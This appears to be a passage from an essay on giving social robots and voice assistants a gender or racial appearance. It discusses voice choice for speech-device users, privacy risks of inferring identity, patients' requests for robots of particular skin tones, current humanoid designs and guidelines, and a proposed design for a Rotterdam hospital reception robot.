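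Matching means something different for people who can't speak and use a speech-generating device, because they use the device's voice as their own to order coffee, argue and tell jokes, while a care robot's voice belongs to the robot. A nonbinary woman of 60 who has to use a young man's voice misrepresents herself whenever she speaks. A range of voices like Székely and Hope's makes sense here, because one nonbinary voice wouldn't suit every nonbinary person, just as one male voice wouldn't suit every man.

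The case for letting these users choose a voice hardly depends on experiments about trust or liking, because most people would think it wrong to assign someone a voice they hated, even if strangers rated it highly.

### Dementia and autism

None of the experiments above tested whether matching helps people with dementia or autistic people, and students' preferences for a chatbot are a poor basis for guessing. Even without this evidence, care homes have used robots with a specific age and gender. Sandygulova and O'Hare mention Zora, software that gives Nao the personality of an eight-year-old girl. Nearly 200 robots ran it, in places including nursing homes and children's rehabilitation centres.

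Zora doesn't resemble the residents of a nursing home, which may be an advantage, since some may prefer the company of a "grandchild" to that of another 85-year-old. But a confused resident might believe that Zora is a real child who needs looking after, and a closer resemblance to a relative would make such mistakes more likely. A trial would need to record distress and confusion as well as smiles.

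An average could hide large differences in what autistic people prefer. One person might find a familiar accent reassuring, while another might prefer a voice that never changes or doesn't sound human. A carer can test this by letting the person try several voices. People who can't easily answer a questionnaire can still show a preference by which robot they approach.

### Who decides what counts as a match?

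A maker can decide in advance to give Black customers, for example, a robot that speaks African American English. This is simple, but it treats all members of a group as if they were alike. Of the 24 African American children in Cassell's study, 22 spoke the dialect in every setting the researchers first observed, one switched depending on the listener, and one spoke only mainstream English. Even the 22 spoke differently when they played teacher. Cassell argues that people don't have one fixed culture, and gives the example of a Brooklyn accent that returns when Cassell is tired or talking to other people from Brooklyn.

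A robot could instead infer the user's identity from their face, voice, name or browsing history. This would save the user from filling in a form, and it is sometimes harmless. If someone speaks to a hotel robot in Spanish, for example, the robot should answer in Spanish. The robot is responding to what the person just did, and the person can easily correct it.

Guessing that someone is Latino or transgender is much more intrusive, because the guess is about who they are. It may also require data that people would rather keep private. People may be willing to tell a machine something personal but not want it to find out by observing them. Liao asked participants how comfortable they were, from 1 to 100, sharing different kinds of data with the chatbot. Sexual orientation averaged 66, location 30, and photos and videos 20.

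Matching a robot's voice to its user can reveal something the user wants to keep private. Suppose a family's robot infers from a teenager's conversations that the teenager is nonbinary, and changes its voice to match. Everyone in the kitchen would hear the change and could guess the reason, which could seriously harm the teenager even if the company never leaked any data.

Mistakes would also be unevenly distributed. Suppose a robot guesses ethnicity from speech with 95% accuracy, and a tenth of its users belong to a minority. Out of 1,000 users, it would correctly identify 95 of the 100 minority users but also misidentify 45 of the other 900 as belonging to the minority. Nearly a third of the people given the "minority" version of the robot would therefore get it by mistake. A system that recognises only men and women will misclassify every nonbinary user, however accurate it is with everyone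 else.

A robot can offend people even when it guesses their background correctly. If it greets a Black customer in standard English, then switches to African American English after hearing a few words, the customer may well think it is mocking them.

Letting users choose their robot avoids most of these problems. They don't have to explain their choice, and the company doesn't need to record their race or gender to offer it. They can also choose a robot that doesn't resemble them. Of the 16 people Liao interviewed, four wanted a chatbot of their own race, but seven wanted a female one and four had no preference.

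But people's choices can reflect stereotypes as well as identity. In *'No, not that voice again!'*, Pradhan, Erete and colleagues invited older adults to customise the human characteristics of a voice assistant, and the exercise revealed the participants' stereotypes and assumptions. Letting users choose also works badly for a robot in a hospital lobby, which meets hundreds of people a day and can't change its face for each of them.

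### A patient who wants a light-skinned robot

Suppose a hospital has robots that help patients wash and dress. A White patient refuses a dark-skinned robot and asks for a light-skinned one. Another patient asks for a robot that looks and sounds female. Should the hospital grant either request?

Most people would treat a patient's request for a human nurse of a particular sex differently from a request for one of a particular race. If a woman wants another woman to wash her, a decent hospital tries to arrange it. Her reason may be modesty, religion or a past assault, and none of these implies that men are inferior nurses. But a hospital that agreed to a patient's request for no Black nurses would be acting on the patient's contempt, and it would humiliate the nurses and might deprive them of work.

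A robot can't be humiliated or lose a day's pay, so the strongest objection to a patient's request for a carer of a particular race doesn't apply to robots. If a patient at home buys a light-colored robot, for whatever reason, it is hard to name anyone who would have grounds to complain, and there is little evidence that the purchase will change how the patient treats people.

In a hospital, though, a patient who refuses a dark robot may still hurt a person. The nurse who has to swap it for a light one may be Black, and will know what the patient means when he says he won't have "one of those" touching him. If the hospital then buys only light robots because patients object to them less, that is all patients and visitors will see.

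A White patient may ask for a light robot because he likes one that resembles him, just as some of Liao's Black participants liked Ebony, and not out of contempt. One way to tell is to ask whether he would accept a silver robot. If he would happily take a silver one but not a dark one, he isn't looking for resemblance.

Hospitals can't interview every patient about their choice of robot, and even sincere answers, such as that a light robot looks calmer, might not reveal whether race influenced the choice. When He and colleagues asked people to explain their choices, people more often cited feelings for light colours and practical function for dark ones, but hardly anyone mentioned race.

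The hospital would do better not to offer skin tones. Silver and teal robots were popular in He and colleagues' experiments, and a patient can't reject a robot's race if it doesn't seem to have one. But a Black patient who would have liked a dark robot couldn't have one. Offering dark robots to Black patients but not light robots to White ones would protect that choice, though staff would then have to decide who counted as Black.

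If a hospital already has robots in several skin tones, it shouldn't make choosing a robot by race a routine part of the service. But it should make an exception for a patient who is terrified or confused and won't accept care otherwise. The same exception would burden a human nurse, but staff can quietly swap one robot for another so that the patient gets washed.

The request for a female robot is easier to grant, since changing a voice takes seconds. A woman who has been assaulted by a man may find a male voice frightening even though she knows it comes from a machine. Someone who just thinks washing people is women's work has a worse reason, but the hospital can't easily tell which reason a patient has, and refusing both patients would hurt the woman who was assaulted.

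A patient who asks for a female nurse usually cares about who sees her body. A care robot has cameras, and the people who can watch the video may be men. A female voice could falsely reassure her that no men will see her, so the hospital should tell her who can watch the video before asking which voice she would like.

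## What do designers, manufacturers and guidelines do in practice?

Even if a hospital decides against skin tones, someone still has to choose the robot's colour and voice. In *Robots are Coming! But Should They be Gendered?*, the historian of science Schiebinger lists six things a designer could do about gender: challenge stereotypes, let users customise the robot, make it genderless, make it gender-fluid, take it out of human social relations, or give it an identity that only robots have. Several options overlap, and Schiebinger gives each only a line, so it is easier to sort them by what the designer changes.

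### The options

Designers can give a robot few human cues by leaving off hair and most of the face, choosing a colour that no human skin has, and using lights or beeps where the robot doesn't need words. People then have little from which to infer gender or race, and they may put the robot in a category of its own, as most people did with the industrial robot Cody. But once a robot talks, its voice and accent bring back many of the cues the designer removed.

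SoftBank's robot Pepper mixes gender cues. Schiebinger thinks its hairless head looks boyish, its narrow waist and skirt-like legs look feminine, and its childish voice could belong to a boy or a girl. Mixed cues may keep people from settling on either gender, but people often choose one anyway, and their choice varies by country. SoftBank insisted that Pepper was gender-neutral, but Schiebinger noticed in 2019 that the company's own website called the robot "he".

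A designer can also choose cues that run against the stereotype for the job, such as a male voice for a cleaning robot. This is the most direct way to try to weaken a stereotype, whereas the first two options are only meant to avoid repeating it. But the designer has to know which stereotypes the users hold, because a male voice on a nursing robot doesn't challenge any stereotype in a place where most nurses are men.

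A company that sells many robots can offer a range of colours, voices and bodies, so that no single group becomes the standard. But if customers choose robots for jobs as people did in the experiments by He and colleagues, the dark robots will tend to be used on building sites and the light ones in hospitals.

Random assignment breaks this link between appearance and job. If a computer randomly decides which robot goes to which ward, nobody's stereotypes can affect the result. This works best with many robots, because chance can reproduce the stereotype when there are only a few. If a hospital tosses a coin for the voice of its reception robot and again for the robot that explains test results, it will get a female receptionist and a male expert a quarter of the time. Random assignment also ignores patients who have a good reason to want a particular voice.

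The last option is to let users choose a voice from a menu. A default is convenient, but everyone who never opens the settings will keep it. Without a default, every user has to choose, which takes time and lets people choose by stereotype. The company still has a little influence even then, because some voice has to come first on the list.

### What makers do now

Until 2021, Siri spoke to Americans in a female voice by default. That year, Apple added two more English voices and began asking English-speaking users to pick a voice when they set up a device. Apple added a gender-neutral option in 2022, according to Reese (2023), writing for Stanford's business school.

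For these users, Apple's change removed one premise of UNESCO's 2019 argument, that assistants are female by default. They could still choose a female voice. If most did, their assistants would sound much as before, but Apple would no longer have made the choice for them.

Chatbot makers could simply have their products deny having a gender. When asked about their gender in 2023, ChatGPT and Google's Bard both answered, "I do not have a gender." The same answer would do little to make a talking robot seem genderless, because listeners have usually assigned it a gender before it finishes the sentence.

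Among current humanoids, NEO shows most clearly how designers think about gender. 1X, based in Palo Alto, began taking orders for the $20,000 household robot in October 2025. Eberhardt's *Inside the company building America's first mail-order servant robot* quotes the head of design, Dar Sleeper, as saying that a robot's body quickly becomes either "sexualized or scary". Broad shoulders felt threatening, and a narrow waist looked "a little too sexy". The team decided to make NEO genderless and, if anything, slightly cartoonish. It has round eyes, and oval "ears" that light up when it is listening, so it can show attention without a human expression.

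1X's founder used Baymax, the inflatable robot carer in the film *Big Hero 6*, as the model for NEO and liked the comfort it gave to a child, according to Cool Hunting's *1X's Dar Sleeper Wants the Future to Feel Familiar*. Baymax has almost no face or figure, but it has a man's voice and the other characters call it "he". A designer can therefore remove nearly every visual gender cue and still have a male character. 1X built NEO's text-to-speech model itself, which should give the company more control over the voice's gender than a supplier's list of voices would.

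*NEO Home Robot*, the launch announcement by Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), and 1X's product page, *NEO*, both call the robot "it" throughout. Sleeper is less consistent when he talks. In a podcast interview, Modern CTO's *When Will Robots Live With Us?*, he described a room in the factory as "NEO's last stop before he goes out in the world" and said he loved "the guy" too much to beat him up. He sometimes said "it" as well, and a pronoun in casual speech doesn't prove that he imagines a man. But if the person who designed a robot to be genderless calls it "he", many of its owners probably will too.

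NEO comes in a knitted suit in tan, grey or dark brown. Sleeper told Eberhardt that these colours would fit any home, and another designer, Danny Chambers, wanted the robot to feel more like a couch than a refrigerator. But tan and dark brown are also skin colours, and Chambers mentioned an "interesting dialogue around whether this is skin or clothing". If people see the dark brown suit as skin, the robot is a brown servant that arrives in a box, which is what Sparrow warned about. The visible knit probably helps people to see it as clothing. 1X could check by asking people who had never heard of NEO to describe the three versions.

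A neutral body doesn't change the work a robot does. The designer Madeline Gannon told Eberhardt that household robots mostly take over work done by "female labour or immigrant labour". People who associate housework with women may still do so, whatever the robot's shape.

Figure, another American company, names its robots after itself, numbers them, and calls them "it". Figure says owners of the Figure 03 can remove its soft coverings without tools and dress the robot in other clothes. People already dress their pets, and Sleeper expects robot clothes to become an industry. Owners would then decide part of how a robot is gendered, since they could dress a genderless one in an apron or a tie. Figure's advertising also works against the neutral name, because it invites customers to interact with the robot "like you would with a human", and people who do so are likely to apply their habits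 about gender to it.

The Chinese company Unitree gives its robots names such as G1 and H1, which suggest no gender or nationality. Sleeper, a competitor, told Modern CTO that the owner of a Unitree robot has to become a "full-time roboticist" to get it working. If so, the laboratory or start-up that buys the robot will often decide how it talks, and Unitree's own choices matter less.

### The argument about Optimus

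Tesla's Optimus has a masculine name. *Optimus* is the masculine form of the Latin word for "best", and many people know it from Optimus Prime, a male-voiced robot in the *Transformers* films. But the public argument over Tesla's robot has been about its black and white colouring.

When Tesla presented its idea for a humanoid robot in 2021, a dancer in a white bodysuit and a black mask stood in for the robot. This made the critic Davi Ottenheimer think of blackface. Scientific American reports that Edward Jones-Imhotep, a historian of science and technology, told WIRED he also saw a link. Sparrow, by contrast, thinks he sees the robot as White.

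These views can be reconciled. Blackface involved a White performer wearing black make-up, so someone could see both a White figure and a reference to blackface. Ottenheimer was also responding to a dancer on a stage, whereas a factory visitor would see a machine carrying boxes.

Sparrow is guessing at Tesla's motives when he suspects that the company added the black parts to make the design easier to defend. There are more ordinary explanations, such as that a dark visor hides cameras. If he is right, the plan partly failed, because the black head reminded critics of blackface. These experts' impressions don't show what most people see. Tesla could learn more by asking a few hundred people to describe the robot in their own words.

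### What guidance asks for

UNESCO followed its 2019 report on voice assistants with a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its 193 member states adopted in November 2021. Under its chapter on gender, governments should keep gender stereotypes out of AI systems, find and correct existing ones, and fund plans for gender equality in technology. Elsewhere, it says people should be able to tell easily whether they are dealing with a living being or a machine that imitates one, and to refuse the machine and ask for a person. The recommendation isn't legally binding, and it doesn't specify whether a female voice at a reception desk counts as a stereotype.

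Gendered Innovations, a project at Stanford that Schiebinger directs, gives designers more detailed advice. Gendered Innovations' *Analyzing Gender and Intersectionality in Social Robots* is a checklist with five parts:

1. Involve users who vary in gender, ethnicity, age, income, disability and body size, and ask whether any feature reinforces existing inequalities.
2. Ask whether the robot could promote equality, for example by challenging a stereotype.
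3. Check the features that lead people to see a gender, including name, colour, face, pitch, personality and job.
4. Test how the user's gender and the robot's apparent gender affect the interaction.
5. Consider the place where people will use the robot, including local gender norms and the possibility of racial bias.

The third part is particularly useful, because a team that has agreed on a "neutral" robot may never have thought of the robot's job as a gender cue. The checklist is weaker on race, which comes up only in the list of users to involve and in a question at the end. It also offers no way to resolve conflicting answers, for example when users like a feature that reinforces a stereotype. Schiebinger proposes a Hippocratic oath for roboticists, to help or at least do no harm, but this doesn't settle such conflicts either.

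Winkle and colleagues' 2023 feminist principles for human–robot interaction focus more on power. As Dennler and colleagues summarise them in *Designing Robot Identity*, researchers should examine the robot's position in an interaction, how users' experiences affect how they see it, and how research can challenge existing power structures. A designer applying these principles would ask who gives orders to whom, as well as whether the robot looks female.

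In an experiment by Dennler and colleagues, a robot took instructions as a hotel receptionist in one video and gave them as a medical professional in another. Participants rated the medical robot as less warm, less competent and more discomforting (p < .001 for each). Other differences between the videos may explain these ratings, such as being examined being less pleasant than changing a booking. But if people generally prefer robots that take orders, a company that follows its customer ratings will keep making robots more deferential.

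He and colleagues advise companies to question practical-sounding requests that touch on race, such as a builder's request for brown robots that hide the dirt. For very humanlike robots, they recommend an obviously non-human finish such as metallic silver. They also doubt that a dark version alone would make Black users trust a robot, because Black participants who chose a dark robot gave practical reasons 75% of the time.

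This advice isn't legally binding. The EU's AI Act is law, and although it doesn't regulate a robot's apparent gender or race, two of its rules affect these designs. Companies must make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Act also bans systems that use biometric data, such as faces or voices, to infer people's race or sexual orientation, which would rule out some forms of automatic matching. ISO 13482, an international safety standard for personal care robots, deals mainly with physical dangers such as collisions. Discrimination law may matter more than either, because a hospital could face legal action if its robot, whatever its colour, recognised one ethnic group's speech much less accurately than another's.

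### A reception robot in Rotterdam

Suppose a hospital in Rotterdam wants a humanoid robot to greet visitors, check them in and direct them to the right clinic. The city has large Dutch, Surinamese, Turkish and Moroccan communities. The robot will meet hundreds of people a day, so it can't resemble each of them. Most of the relevant experiments used American participants, so the hospital should expect to revise its first design.

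The hospital could choose a washable teal covering. In experiments by He and colleagues, teal was nearly as popular for a hospital as the light skin tone, the most popular colour. Silver did almost as well, but Sparrow suspects that people see silver as White, and Sleeper finds shiny metal cold. Choosing teal over the light skin tone rests on a value judgement that the experiments can't settle, namely that a front-desk robot shouldn't look like a member of any ethnic group.

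The robot would have simple eyes and no nose, lips or hair, because participants objected to human skin tones more often as the robots became more humanlike. It would wear a plain tabard with the symbol for information and no tie or bow. In *Designing Robot Identity*, 29 of 54 descriptions of a robot in receptionist's clothes mentioned customer service, compared with 8 of 39 for the same robot unclothed.

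**Name.** The robot could go by the word for "reception" in whatever language it is speaking. A German or Turkish name alone changed how Germans rated a robot, so a Dutch name might please some visitors at the expense of others. Avoiding a Dutch name gives up a possible advantage with the largest group, which is another value judgement. The hospital needn't worry much about pronouns. Turkish has only one word for "he", "she" and "it". Dutch speakers will tend to call the robot *hij* ("he") because of the noun's grammar, but the noun's grammatical gender made almost no difference to how Germans rated robots.

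A gender-ambiguous voice would fit the rest of the design but not a hospital lobby, because people seem to need time to get used to such voices and most visitors will talk to the robot for only a minute. The hospital could instead record a natural-sounding male and female voice in each language and use each on half the days of the month, in random order. The evidence that a robot's gender has little effect on trust suggests that this would do little harm to visitors' trust. Some customers of service robots preferred female ones, so the decision not to use a female voice every day rests on values rather than on customer preference.

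The robot should greet visitors with a wave rather than a handshake. Schiebinger describes an experiment in which people touched a Nao robot's hands and feet without trouble, but showed signs of physiological arousal when asked to touch its buttocks or where its genitals would be. If people apply rules about touch even to a small plastic robot, one that offers its hand may embarrass visitors who don't shake hands with the opposite sex.

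A spoken welcome in five languages would take about ten seconds, too long for someone late for an appointment. The robot could show the greetings on a screen and answer in whatever language the visitor uses. If someone speaks Dutch with a Turkish accent, the robot should reply in Dutch.

Visitors should be able to change the robot's language, voice, speed and volume, and to call a member of staff with one button. The choice of voices should include an ambiguous one. The robot would return to the day's voice after each conversation. It shouldn't try to guess anyone's ethnicity or gender, to protect visitors' privacy.

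Before opening day, the hospital should check that the robot understands everyone. Suppose it sends 2% of native Dutch speakers to the wrong clinic, and 8% of people with a Moroccan accent. No experiment can determine how large a gap is acceptable. Waiting until the gap closes would deny a useful service to visitors the robot already understands, but not waiting would create another obstacle for people who may already find the hospital hard to use. Not waiting seems worse to most people who care about fairness, especially since staff can keep helping everyone in the meantime.

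The hospital should also ask roughly 60 people from each community to describe the robot in their own words, using a question that doesn't mention gender or race. If 20% of a group called it a woman, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, so the hospital could detect only large differences between groups. It would still catch a serious mistake, such as a tabard that most Turkish visitors took for a dress.

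The trial should include a touchscreen with no body. Gannon pointed out to Eberhardt that people want clean dishes and don't particularly want a robot to wash them. Similarly, hospital visitors want to find the right clinic. If a screen and better signs get them there just as quickly, the hospital can save the money it would spend on a robot and doesn't have to choose the robot's colour.
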